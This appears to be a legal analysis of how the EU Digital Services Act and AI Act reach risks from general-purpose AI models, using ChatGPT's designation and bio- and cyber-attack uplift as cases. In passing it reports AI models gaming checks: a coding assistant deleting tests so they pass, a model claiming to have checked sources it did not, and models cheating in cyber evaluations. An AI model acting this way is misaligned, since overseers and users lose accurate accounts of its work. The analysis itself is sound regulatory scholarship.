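# Risks that come from general-purpose AI models: what the EU's Digital Services Act can reach, and how the gaps between it and the AI Act might be filled

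## The two laws and the risks that come from a model itself

The Digital Services Act (DSA) and the Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) are European Union (EU) regulations that apply directly in all member states. The DSA, from 2022, sets duties for companies that carry, store or index other people's information, such as internet providers, web hosts, social networks, online marketplaces and search engines. The AI Act, from 2024, sets duties for companies that develop, sell or use AI, and has a separate chapter for developers of large models such as those behind ChatGPT. Both laws require certain companies to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and the European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises those companies under both.

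The DSA was designed mostly for cases where a platform spreads harmful material to millions of people. Some AI risks come from the model itself, which may pursue an aim that nobody gave it, or supply a user with the know-how for a weapon, in any product that contains it. How far the DSA reaches such risks is unsettled. This matters because companies now build AI models into search engines and social networks that the DSA already covers, and because the DSA allows higher fines against a large company than the AI Act's rules on models do.

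### Model, system and service

OpenAI's products illustrate the three things that the two laws regulate. A GPT model is a very large set of numbers that OpenAI produces by training on text, images and code. Given an input, it computes an output. On its own, it has no user interface and no access to the web. ChatGPT is the product around the model: the app and website, the standing instructions that set the model's tone and limits, the filters that block some requests, and the tools with which the model can run code or open files. ChatGPT search is a function of that product that looks up web pages, from which the model writes an answer with links. ChatGPT's designation under the DSA depends on this function. OpenAI also sells access to its models through a programming interface, so the same GPT model can be used in ChatGPT, a bank's help desk and an independent developer's coding tool.

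The AI Act has separate terms for the first two. *Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, defines a "general-purpose AI model" as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can integrate into many kinds of product. It defines an "AI system" as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that contains a GPT model. A company that builds a model into a system is a "downstream provider", even if the model is its own, so OpenAI is both a model provider and a downstream provider.

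A developer cannot avoid the rules on models by keeping its model inside its own product. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, explains that a model counts as being on the market as soon as its developer offers a system that contains it. An exception applies only if the model serves purely internal processes, does not affect people's rights and carries no systemic risk.

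The DSA has no term for an AI model. It regulates services, meaning what a company offers to users. The closest term in its text is "algorithmic systems", which it does not define. The examples in its recitals (the introductory paragraphs that guide interpretation) are mainly software that ranks posts and selects advertisements.

### Intrinsic risks and risks of spread

An intrinsic risk comes from what a model can do or tends to do, whichever service it runs in. One way to recognise such a risk is to imagine moving the model from one product to another. If OpenAI moved a model from ChatGPT to a coding tool, its skill at finding security holes would move with it. A social network's tendency to promote angry posts comes from the network's ranking rules, so it would stay with the network.

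Intrinsic risks come in two main kinds, misalignment and harmful capabilities. Misalignment is a model's tendency to act against what its developers or users intend. For example, a coding assistant told to make a program pass its tests may delete the tests. Misalignment is mostly a nuisance in a model with few abilities, but a more capable model that works alone for hours with access to passwords and tools could do something much worse. A harmful capability is an ability that materially helps someone cause serious harm, for example with a biological or cyber attack. Even an obedient model with such an ability can be very dangerous, because it may do exactly what a malicious user asks.

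Risks of spread, by contrast, grow with the audience. A false report that a polling station has closed does little damage if three people read it but a great deal if 300,000 do. The platform has much control over how many people see the post, because it can rank it lower, label it or take it down. *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act*, a survey of the debate over these duties, finds a strong consensus that disinformation is among the key systemic risks under the DSA.

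A model's harmful capabilities can cause damage even if only one person uses them. If a model guides one competent person through growing a pathogen, the answer sits in a private chat, so there is no post to demote and no wider audience to keep from seeing it. A misaligned model that deletes a company's files may cause harm without anyone reading its output.

Some risks come from a model and a platform together, as when a model makes fake nude images and a social network spreads them. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) treats the combination of models and platforms as a separate source of systemic risk, because a platform can spread one model's bad output widely enough to make it a problem for society.

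### What the DSA requires of the largest services

The DSA applies only to "intermediary services". The text that the Council of the EU (2022) published when the law was adopted lists three types: "mere conduit" services, which transmit information; "caching" services, which store it briefly to speed up transmission; and "hosting" services, which store it at a user's request. All three handle information that comes from users, whereas a chatbot's answer comes from the provider's own model. Calvet-Bademunt and Barata (2024) therefore argued in *The Digital Services Act Meets the AI Act* that standalone generative AI fits none of the three types, though they added that the line between such tools and search engines was becoming hard to draw. Hacker and colleagues likewise place models outside the DSA unless they are part of a platform or search engine. Offering a chatbot through an app store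 does not bring it under the DSA either, because Article 2(2) excludes services that are not themselves intermediaries, even if an intermediary delivers them.

The duties on systemic risk apply to a still smaller group. Under Article 33, they cover only online platforms and online search engines that have at least 45 million average monthly active users in the EU, roughly a tenth of the population, and that the Commission has designated. Online platforms store users' information and disseminate it to the public. Online search engines let users search in principle all websites and return results "in any format". A platform's active users are people who have posted something or seen what others posted, while a search engine's are people who have entered a query and seen the results. The Commission can rely on the company's figures or on any other information it has. The duties begin four months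 after the Commission notifies the company, and it must end the designation if the service stays below the threshold for a full year.

The threshold depends only on the number of users, so a shopping site with fifty million users and no AI is above it, but a chatbot with two million users is below it even if its model could help design a pathogen.

Under Article 34(1), providers of designated services must assess the systemic risks in the EU that stem from the "design or functioning" of a service or of its "related systems", a term that takes in algorithmic systems. They must also assess the risks that arise from the way people use the service. The article names four categories:

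- the spread of illegal content through the service;
- negative effects on fundamental rights, such as privacy, freedom of expression, non-discrimination and the rights of the child;
- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security;
- negative effects in relation to gender-based violence, public health and minors, and serious harm to people's physical or mental well-being.

Article 34 requires the assessment to "include" these risks, and Palumbo (2026), in *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation*, reads the list as open-ended. The named categories are broad in any case, since the terms "public security" and "public health" are not limited to harm spread through posts. However, the recitals focus on fake accounts, bots, disinformation campaigns, recommendation software and addictive interfaces. The recital on the third category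 mentions public security without giving an example, so it offers little basis for objecting if a provider leaves weapons out of its assessment.

Providers must repeat the assessment at least once a year. They must also do one before launching any function likely to have a critical impact on the risks, and a new AI assistant inside a social network could well qualify. Under Recital 79, they should weigh severity as well as probability, and could consider how many people a harm might affect and whether it could be reversed. Those criteria would give some weight to a small chance of a very large disaster, provided that the risk falls under Article 34.

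Article 35 then obliges providers to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks they have found, with particular regard to the effects on fundamental rights. Its examples include changing the service's design or features, terms and conditions, content moderation and advertising. Two examples closer to AI models are "testing and adapting their algorithmic systems" and clearly marking generated or manipulated images, audio and video that could pass for real. The list does not mention retraining a model, but it is only illustrative. Providers also keep a good deal of choice. Palumbo finds no indication that they must mitigate every risk they identify, although the Commission supervises their decisions.

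Each provider must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor gives a positive opinion, a positive opinion with comments, or a negative opinion. Unless the opinion is positive without comments, the provider has a month to set out what it will change or why it will not. The Commission can inspect premises and order access to databases and algorithms. If it finds that a provider has intentionally or negligently broken the rules, it can fine the provider up to 6% of its total worldwide annual turnover.

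### What the AI Act requires of model developers

Under the AI Act, the assessment starts with the model. Article 3(65) defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the developer through the companies that build on its model to their customers.

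Which risks count depends on the word "specific", and Hacker and colleagues set out three readings of it. On the first, a type of risk counts only if older models do not pose it at all. This would exclude almost everything, since older models can also help a little with cyber attacks or disinformation. On the second, a risk counts if it is significantly greater in the most advanced models than in the rest. On the third, a risk counts if the most advanced models have the relevant ability, even if ordinary models share it. Hacker and colleagues would prefer a more open definition but conclude that the second reading prevails, partly because it fits the Commission's guidelines.

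That reading suits harmful capabilities well, such as when a model gives an attacker much more help than its predecessors did. It suits false answers badly, because newer models tend to give fewer of them, even if the remaining ones may be more convincing. The authors regard this as a flaw in the AI Act and think that the DSA identifies systemic risk better. Their criticism is persuasive for harms such as discrimination or misinformation, which ordinary models can cause on a large scale. But the AI Act is better at identifying the gravest intrinsic risks, because its definition starts from capability. As Palumbo points out, a model can pose a systemic risk under that law even if it has few customers.

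Under Article 51, a model comes under the stricter rules if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a figure that PPC Land (2025) reproduces in its copy of the Commission's guidelines. A floating-point operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as one multiplication, on numbers in the form computers use for decimals. A machine that performed a billion billion of these operations every second would need about 116 days to reach the threshold.

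The computation threshold is an imperfect proxy for capability, which is harder to measure. Developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computation, so a dangerous model could fall below the threshold. A developer whose model exceeds it can contest the presumption by showing from the model's capabilities that it poses no systemic risk, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains.

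Article 55 places four duties on the developer of a model with systemic risk, which Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) summarises:

- It must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave.
- It must assess and mitigate the systemic risks that the model may pose.
- It must monitor, report and address serious incidents.
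- It must maintain an adequate level of cybersecurity protection.

The second duty applies earlier than anything in the DSA. It covers risks from a model's development as well as from its release and use, so the developer must comply before any service exists. A Code of Practice from July 2025 gives developers a way to show that they comply.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*). The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion would face a maximum fine of €600 million under the AI Act and €1.2 billion under the DSA.

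Recital 110 of the AI Act shows the lawmakers' concern with intrinsic risk most clearly. It refers to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", which describes misalignment. It also covers models that can lower the barriers to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, help attackers find and exploit software flaws, interfere with critical infrastructure, or copy themselves. It overlaps with the Digital Services Act by including illegal and false content and threats to democratic processes. The recital also states that a model's risk varies with its access to tools, its autonomy and how its developer releases it, so the surrounding product can increase or reduce a risk that starts in the model.

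Recital 110 shows what the drafters meant the definition to cover, though it creates no duty by itself. The DSA has no counterpart to it. According to EUR-Lex (2026), the EU's official database of law, the DSA was signed on 19 October 2022, six weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### Four questions for any case

Whether the DSA can reach a particular model risk depends on four questions:

1. Is there a designated service?
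2. Is the harm in an Article 34 category?
3. Does the risk stem from that service's design, functioning or use in the EU?
4. Can an Article 35 measure change the model, or only what surrounds it?

If there is no designated service, Articles 34 and 35 do not apply, however dangerous the model is. Some lighter duties may remain. For instance, a website of any size that hosts files for its users must still let people report illegal content.

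The categories in the second question are broad enough to cover most harms to people. A biological attack would damage public health, and a cyber attack on a power grid would damage public security. Loss of control over a model fits less easily, because it describes how a harm comes about without specifying the harm. A provider would have to identify a resulting effect that Article 34 covers.

The third question is probably the hardest. On a narrow reading, a risk stems from a service only if it originates there. The risk from a model that can find security holes equally well through its developer's programming interface would fail that test. On a wider reading, it is enough that the service contributes to the risk. The wording gives the wider reading some support, because Article 34 extends to "related systems" and to use of the service, and under Recital 84 providers should examine the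 elements that "may contribute to the risks". A designated service that offers a dangerous ability to 45 million people, free and without requiring technical skill, arguably makes its own contribution. The size of that contribution would depend on how easily those people could get the same ability elsewhere.

The fourth question concerns remedies. A provider can add filters, restrict tools, exclude minors or switch off a feature without changing the model. Other remedies change the model itself, such as retraining it to refuse certain requests or removing dangerous knowledge from it. Article 35's reference to adapting algorithmic systems could cover such changes where the provider of the service also develops the model. A provider that licenses its model from another company can usually only ask for changes or choose a different supplier. Even if the model is changed, the change may affect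 only the copy inside the designated service, while the developer continues to sell the old version to everyone else.

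## ChatGPT as a designated search engine: how much of the service is covered

ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot to come under the DSA's strictest duties. OpenAI runs the service and develops its model, so it can change either. It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the duties cover. The Commission designated it as a search engine, but people also use it to draft letters, write code or talk through a problem, often without any web search. If the duties cover only searches, a dangerous answer that the model generates without searching the web may fall outside them.

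### How the Commission reached its decision

OpenAI added web search to ChatGPT in October 2024. A year later it reported that this function had averaged 120.4 million monthly users in the EU over the six months to 30 September 2025 (Lorente and Gardhouse, *Between search and platform*, 2026). The DSA's threshold for designation is 45 million. OpenAI had counted only users of the search function, and the Commission had to decide whether to treat that function as a distinct service or as part of the whole chatbot (Jahangir, *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI’s ChatGPT Under the DSA. What Does That Mean?*, 2025). In December 2025, members of the European Parliament from several parties asked the Commission much the same question, and also whether a split would leave regulatory gaps, according to the regulatory news service MLex.

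Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told members of the Parliament on 2 February 2026 that the Commission aimed to finish in the first quarter, but it took longer. Stieffatre's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a ‘Very Large Online Platform’* quoted a Commission source who likened ChatGPT to a search engine because it can direct people to websites. The source added that the conclusion would have been different for a chatbot inside a social network, such as Grok on X.

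The Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine on 31 August 2026. OpenAI had by then reported an average of 159.1 million monthly search users for the six months to March 2026, according to the company disclosure cited by Search Engine Journal. That is about a third more than the October figure and three and a half times the threshold for designation. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) lists 364 million users for Google Search and 119 million for Microsoft's Bing, which places ChatGPT between the two search engines the Commission had designated earlier. The companies count their users themselves, and the Commission publishes the numbers without endorsing the method.

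The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives OpenAI until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties. In two sentences of its full press release, the Commission reasons that ChatGPT is an AI system that responds to prompts and queries, "including by searching the web", and is therefore a "hybrid service" that qualifies as an online search engine. The Commission had not yet published the decision itself when Tobias Mast, a researcher at the Leibniz Institute for Media Research, commented on it on 3 September in *Stricter EU Rules for ChatGPT* (2026). The early debate about the decision's scope therefore rests largely on those two sentences.

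Amazon and Zalando challenged their designations in the EU courts, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. There is no public sign that OpenAI has done the same. The deadline for such a challenge, two months from notification plus ten days, passed in November. The AZB's *ChatGPT Faces Tougher EU Scrutiny Under New Digital Safety Rules* reports that the company said it was preparing to meet the new requirements.

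### What counts as a search engine

Under Article 3(j), an online search engine is an intermediary service that lets users search, in principle, all websites, or all websites in a particular language. Users can enter a query on any subject, as a keyword, voice request, phrase or other input. The service must return results "in any format" in which they can find information related to their query.

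ChatGPT with web search easily meets most of this definition. A prompt is a query. OpenAI relies partly on other companies' search services, and website owners can keep their pages out of the results. But Lorente and Gardhouse argue that the words "in principle" allow for such gaps, noting that even Google indexes only about 400 billion documents out of trillions of pages. A written summary is also a format for results like any other. Schaal, Lenner and Akinyemi built their case for designation on this point in Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026), while noting that no court had yet applied Article 3(j) to generative AI.

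Recital 119 of the AI Act supports them. It describes a chatbot that searches, in principle, all websites, adds the results to its existing knowledge and then generates a single output from several sources. The EU adopted this text two years after the DSA, and a recital in one law cannot change a definition in another. Still, the recital is good evidence of how lawmakers understood the definition by 2024.

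Under the recital, writing the answer is a step in the search, so the model that writes the answer is part of the search engine. OpenAI could hardly argue that the DSA covers the retrieval of web pages but not the model that determines what the user is told about them.

But the recital applies only "to the extent that" a chatbot performs searches, which suggests that ChatGPT is not a search engine when it answers without searching. Lorente and Gardhouse think answering this way differs less from searching than it seems to. Training compresses patterns from much of the internet into the model's parameters (the numbers that make it up), and they cite research in which models retrieved many facts through simple transformations of their internal representations, a process somewhat like looking them up. Users also want the same kind of answer to the same kind of question whether or not ChatGPT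 searches.

Their argument is weakest here, because the definition requires a search of websites, and a model that answers from its parameters does not search any. On their reading, a language model running offline on a laptop would also perform the function of a search engine. The rule for counting users is another difficulty, because it refers to people who see information that the search engine has indexed. Lorente and Gardhouse concede that this is "potentially problematic" for ChatGPT without web access.

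They have a better argument based on how the product works. ChatGPT can automatically determine when to search the web, and it did so for 46% of queries, according to a 2025 figure they cite. A user might ask about a drug's side effects and get an answer from the web, then ask about the dose and get one from the model's training. The second answer may also draw on the pages retrieved for the first. Applying the law to only half of that conversation would make little sense to the user and would be hard for a regulator.

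### Whether a chatbot can be an intermediary

The definition also requires an "intermediary service", but the DSA does not assign search engines to any of the three types it recognises: mere conduit, caching and hosting. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that search engines are hosting services, since they store people's queries and use them to improve and personalise results. They add that the DSA often treats search engines together with online platforms, which are hosting services by definition, and that lawmakers dropped a proposal to list search engines separately. The dropped proposal is weak evidence, because lawmakers may have wanted to leave the matter open.

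Joan Barata, a visiting law professor in Porto, argued in 2024 that standalone generative AI fits none of the three types, and later told Jahangir that a designation would be "a bit surprising". Barata considers only some features of ChatGPT to be search in the strict sense, and would separate tools that purely assist a search from those that deliver an elaborated answer, even if the answer started from a search. This distinction would exclude much of ChatGPT search itself, and is hard to reconcile with the words "in any format" or with Recital 119, which describes such an answer.

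The objection to treating ChatGPT as a host is stronger. Hacker, Engel and Mauer made it in 2023, in a passage that Lorente and Gardhouse quote. When someone posts bomb instructions on a social network, the network stores text that the user supplied, but when someone asks a chatbot for them, the model produces the text. They also relied on a 2011 judgment by the EU's Court of Justice that a host can lose its protection if it gives up its neutral position, for example by promoting what its users offer for sale. A company whose model writes the content goes further than that.

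Marco Bassini and Andrea Palumbo reach a similar view in Verfassungsblog's *Beyond Intermediaries* (2026). Intermediaries have special protection from liability for illegal content because they neither create it nor exercise editorial control over it. A company that generates the content itself looks more like a publisher.

Lorente and Gardhouse accept that the model's answers are not hosted content. They base their case on two other things that ChatGPT stores, prompts and custom GPTs. Users write the prompts and can return to old conversations, so by using the service they implicitly ask OpenAI to keep what they have written. Custom GPTs are versions of ChatGPT that paying users set up with their own instructions and files. Their creators plainly ask OpenAI to store this material, and they can publish a custom GPT so that any registered user can find it.

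To count as an online platform, a service must also disseminate the information it stores to the public. Prompts do not currently meet this condition because, although a user can share a conversation through a link, ChatGPT has no public gallery where strangers could find it. Public custom GPTs do meet it, so Lorente and Gardhouse classify ChatGPT as a hybrid of search engine and online platform.

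This would extend the DSA's reach to the model. A custom GPT consists of instructions that do nothing until the model carries them out, so the model would be essential to how such a platform functions. But nobody outside OpenAI knows how many people in the EU use custom GPTs. Without evidence of 45 million users, the argument cannot support a second designation of ChatGPT, this time as a very large platform.

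The hosting debate matters most for whether OpenAI is liable as the author of an illegal text. It is a weaker objection to the designation. As Mast points out, even traditional search engines are a special case in a law designed for services that carry other people's content. The DSA names search engines and sets rules for them, so a reading of "intermediary service" that excludes them all cannot be right. It would also have been awkward for OpenAI to object, since it has treated ChatGPT as subject to the general duties for search engines in its transparency reports since 2024.

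### Chat without search as a "related system"

Even if only the search function counts as a search engine, the duties may extend further, because Article 34(1) also covers a service's "related systems". In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) see a case for treating the chat function as a related system. They note that many more people in the EU use ChatGPT than use its search function. The Commission expects to gain powers to investigate the "functionalities behind these services" and, "where applicable, any related system", but it has not said which systems it means.

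The case for coverage is strongest for the model, because it helps select the sources and writes the answer, and so affects every search result a user sees. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that Article 34 would allow the Commission to examine the model's design even if the chat function did not qualify. They point to Recital 84, which lists algorithmic amplification and curation as a source of systemic risk, and compare this with how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites its sources.

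That does not make every use of the model relevant. Article 34 concerns the risks of a service, and it covers other systems only as "related" to that service. OpenAI must assess any tendency of the model to invent quotations from news sites, because that risk arises in search. But it could argue that an ability to plan a laboratory procedure from memory has no connection with search.

It is less clear whether the chat function is covered. Chat shares a window, memory and safety filters with search, and a single conversation can move between the two several times. But if sharing an app were enough, any new product OpenAI added to ChatGPT would fall under the DSA's strictest duties, and the category of search engine would no longer set much of a limit. A sensible middle position would cover chat when it continues from a search or influences what people who search are told, which would still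 include a large part of ordinary use.

How much of ChatGPT is covered affects which advertisements OpenAI must archive. According to PPC Land, OpenAI began showing advertisements to some European users in August 2026, initially choosing them by conversation topic, general location and device type. Designated services must keep a public archive of their advertisements. On the narrowest reading, OpenAI would have to archive an advertisement that appeared with a search answer, but not the same advertisement when it appeared with an answer produced without a search.

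The Commission has designated only part of a service before. It designated Snapchat for its social network but not its messaging, a parallel that Vermeulen and Lemoine mention. More recently, in January 2026, it designated WhatsApp because the app's public Channels had 51.7 million monthly users. Digital Watch's *EU moves closer to decision on ChatGPT oversight* notes that the strict rules do not apply to private messages. An app's designation therefore does not establish which of its functions are covered.

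The parallel has limits, though. The DSA's recitals exclude private messaging from the definition of an online platform because the sender decides who receives a message, but they contain no similar exclusion for conversations with a chatbot. The technology also differs, since the same model in ChatGPT can write both the search answer and the reply that follows, whereas the software that ranks Snapchat's public videos does not write users' private messages.

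In *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT* (Il Sole 24 Ore), Bassini notes that the Commission designated "ChatGPT" and not only its search function, but regards the scope as unsettled. Bassini still expects the Commission to be able to require measures that protect users' mental well-being, including emergency mechanisms. Such measures would achieve little if the duties covered only search, since psychological harm can build up over weeks of conversation without any web query.

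The model is very likely a related system, at least in its role in search. The chat function probably is too, at least where it mixes with search, but OpenAI has a reasonable argument for excluding conversations that never involve the web.

### Replacing the model behind ChatGPT

Suppose OpenAI replaces the model behind ChatGPT with a much more capable one in March 2027, two months after completing its yearly risk assessment. The new model writes both search answers and ordinary replies, while the buttons and menus stay the same.

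Article 34 requires a new assessment before a provider deploys "functionalities" that are likely to have a "critical impact" on the risks it has identified. The DSA does not define either term or mention replacing a model. A new model can add a functionality even if the page looks the same, for example if the old model could only summarise web pages and the new one can log in to websites and fill in forms. A large gain in ability at an old task is less obviously a new functionality, but it can change the risks just as much. OpenAI could argue that a functionality is something users can do, such as uploading a photo, and that a better model behind the same text box adds none, but this reading is too narrow for AI.

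The second condition excludes routine updates, such as faster answers or fixes to formatting errors, because they are unlikely to have a critical impact. A version that is much more persuasive about politics, or much more useful to an attacker, could well have one.

The words "risks identified" may also leave a loophole. If OpenAI left help with weapons out of its January assessment, it might claim that the new model does not affect any risk it has identified. But Article 34 requires providers to identify systemic risks diligently, and a provider should not be able to avoid the second assessment by doing the first one badly. "Risks identified" is therefore better read as covering the risks that a diligent assessment would have found.

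So OpenAI would probably have to assess the new model before releasing it in ChatGPT, though the Commission might have to argue for this. If OpenAI had made the change in December 2026, before the strict duties applied, it would not have needed a separate assessment, but its first yearly assessment would have had to cover the new model.

The assessment would have to compare the service with the new model to the service as it was, in each of the four categories of Article 34:

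- **Illegal content.** How often does the model give instructions for fraud or produce illegal hate speech, including when users rephrase a request or set up a role-play to get round the safeguards?
- **Fundamental rights.** Does it treat groups of people differently or reveal personal data? Which news sites does it cite, and do readers still visit them? Vermeulen and Lemoine stress this last point because Article 34 names media pluralism.
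- **Civic discourse, elections and public security.** Are its answers about candidates and voting rules correct, and how easily can it change people's minds? Does it give more help with cyber attacks or weapons than its predecessor did?
- **Health, minors and well-being.** How often is its medical advice wrong, and how does it respond to a child or to someone in distress?

OpenAI would also have to examine how its filters, terms of use, advertising and data practices affect these risks. Article 34 requires attention to regional and linguistic differences, so tests in English alone would not be enough, since safeguards that work in English may fail in Maltese or Latvian.

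The DSA has no category for dishonest models, but OpenAI would have to assess misalignment for its effects. For example, a model that tends to tell users it has checked a source when it has not could mislead voters or patients. Mathias Vermeulen told Jahangir that existing benchmarks cover only narrow risks such as bias or deception, and that OpenAI could not get by with a "copy/paste job" of its current work. The tests that OpenAI runs on its models for the AI Act would still be a useful start, especially on weapons and cyber attacks. OpenAI would have to supplement them with tests of the whole service, because a search tool or a filter can change what the model does.

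The Commission does not have to approve the result before release, and the DSA sets no waiting period. Any delay would depend mainly on how much of the testing OpenAI had already done and whether it found something it had to fix. Laureline Lemoine expected the duties might slow the release of new features in Europe if companies did not plan for them, and MLex raised the same concern about updates to ChatGPT's models. OpenAI must keep the supporting documents for at least three years and hand them over on request, while the public sees a report only after the yearly audit.

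The assessment would also come late in the model's life. OpenAI could train it, test it and use it inside the company for months before the DSA required anything.

### Uses of the model outside ChatGPT

OpenAI sells the same models in other forms, and the designation does not extend to most of them:

- **Developer access.** OpenAI's programming interface is not a search engine for the public. Each product that another company builds on it would need its own designation, and few have anything like 45 million users in the EU.
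- **Coding agents.** An agent that edits files and runs programs on a developer's computer works on a task and does not offer a search of all websites. It may look up a manual on the way, but that hardly makes it a search engine.
- **Company deployments.** A bank may use the model to answer customers from its own documents, or a drug company may use it to plan experiments. Neither offers users a search of the web.

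Some products are harder to classify. If OpenAI offers a coding agent inside the ChatGPT app, the argument about related systems also applies to it. A business edition of ChatGPT may have the same search function as the public version, but whether the designation covers that edition depends on how the Commission defined the service. Apple's Siri can pass questions to ChatGPT. If ChatGPT then searches the web, the search is probably covered even though the user never opens the ChatGPT app.

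Some of the uses in which a capable model could do the most damage are outside ChatGPT. A coding agent may have access to passwords and company servers, and a developer can use the programming interface to send thousands of requests automatically, without the ChatGPT app's filters. The AI Act's duties on model developers still apply to OpenAI in these cases. But Bassini and Palumbo point out that those duties concern the model before other companies integrate it, and cannot fully deal with risks from an interface or other parts of the finished product.

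### The four questions for ChatGPT

1. **Is there a designated service?** Yes. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine on 31 August 2026, and the strict duties apply from January 2027. Whether they cover conversations without any web search remains unsettled.

2. **Is the harm in an Article 34 category?** Usually. The categories include most of the serious harm that an answer could cause, from illegal content to damage to public health. Misalignment counts only if it leads to a harm of this kind.

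3. **Does the risk stem from that service's design, functioning or use in the EU?** Yes, if the model causes the harm through a search answer. If it does so in ordinary chat, the answer is probably yes where the conversation mixes with search, and open where it does not. Harm through developer access, separate coding agents or another company's product does not stem from ChatGPT.

4. **Can an Article 35 measure change the model, or only what surrounds it?** It can change the model, because OpenAI develops it and Article 35 mentions adapting algorithmic systems. But OpenAI may prefer a measure in the app if that is effective enough. For a chatbot that might encourage self-harm, Bassini and Palumbo suggest warnings, an interruption of the service or contact with emergency services, none of which alters the model. If OpenAI does retrain the model, its other customers benefit only if it gives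 them the new version too, which the DSA does not oblige it to do.

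## Help with biological and cyber attacks: the same capability under each law

Suppose a frontier model (one of the most capable available) gives real help to someone with no training in biology who wants to make a dangerous virus, or to someone who cannot program but wants to break into a hospital's network. The model is doing what its user asks, so the problem is not misalignment. Many people would turn first to ChatGPT, which the DSA now covers at least in part.

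### What tests of models have found

Researchers call the difference a model makes to a person's performance "uplift". To measure it, they compare a group that has a model with a group that has only the internet. Many evaluations are simpler and test the model alone, which shows what information the model can provide but not what a beginner could do with it.

The best models score well above specialists on tests of biology and chemistry knowledge. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, draws on tests of more than 30 models. People with a PhD or similar experience scored 38% on AISI's biology questions and 48% on its chemistry questions, and the best models exceeded these scores by up to 60%. The best models were also up to 90% better than experts at helping to fix laboratory experiments that had gone wrong.

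The evidence on whether models help beginners is mixed. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that non-experts with a model were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus as those with only the internet. The evidence that models help with the laboratory work itself is less clear. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues had 153 novices attempt laboratory tasks modelled on work with viruses. Those with a model did about 1.4 times as well, but the margin of uncertainty ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the model may have made no difference or even held them back. Transformer, however, mentions internal AISI studies in which novices succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help.

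This may be partly because novices use models badly. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with a model answered written biology questions about four times as accurately as novices without one, but did worse than the models alone.

People with training may gain more. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), the document published with the model, reports that PhD-level experts using the model scored almost twice as high on a virus reconstruction task as experts with only the internet. In a trial for the Claude Mythos Preview card (2026), biologists who planned a catastrophic scenario scored 0.64 out of 1 with a model and 0.37 without, though the graders considered no plan fully workable. OpenAI's results suggest more caution about laboratory skills. Its GPT-5.3 Codex scored 43.8% on a test about correcting experimental protocols, against 54% for experts.

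In a cyber attack, the model can do much of the work itself, so the user's lack of skill matters less. According to Hyperight, models' success rate on apprentice-level tasks from the AI Security Institute (AISI) rose from 10% to 50% in a year, and some models completed tasks that usually require a decade of experience. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports a February 2026 estimate that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete alone was doubling every 4.7 months, or increasing almost sixfold in a year. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated multi-step attacks from beginning to end.

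AISI found that models cheated in all of its cyber evaluations, which can inflate their scores, but also that the usual limits on computing power can make models look less capable than they are. On balance, the hypothetical is realistic for cyber attacks. For biology, models' help with planning is well documented, but their help with laboratory work is still disputed.

### Illegal content and illegal activity

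Suppose the novice uses ChatGPT. The first category in Article 34 of the DSA is the dissemination of illegal content. The DSA defines illegal content as information that breaks EU or national law, either in itself or in relation to an activity.

Much of what would help an attacker is legal. Textbooks describe how viruses infect cells, and security firms test their clients' defences with the same attack code that criminals use. Legality often depends on purpose. For example, EU law on terrorist content online covers instructions for weapons or hazardous substances if they are meant to help someone commit a terrorist offence. A user can hide that purpose, or divide the project into many questions that each look harmless, so the most useful help may consist of answers that are each legal.

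Recital 80 extends Article 34's first category to the misuse of services for criminal offences and to illegal activities, such as the sale of banned products. Planning an attack with ChatGPT fits that description even if every answer is legal. But the recital cannot add a category that Article 34 lacks, and Hacker and colleagues read it as requiring some dissemination, amplification or propagation.

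### Whether a private answer is "dissemination"

A person who posts weapon instructions on a social network disseminates them. The word "disseminates" fits less naturally when a chatbot writes an answer that only one person sees.

Recital 14 of the DSA explains a related phrase, "dissemination to the public", as making information easily accessible to a potentially unlimited number of people, whether or not they look at it. A private answer clearly does not meet that definition. Recital 80 also describes the risk in terms of illegal content that spreads rapidly and widely, which a single answer does not do.

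However, Article 34 refers only to "dissemination", without the words "to the public". Lawmakers used the longer phrase to define an online platform, so they may have meant something broader in Article 34. Search engines support this reading, because the first category applies to them even though they too show results to one person at a time. They would have little to assess under that category if it required a public post.

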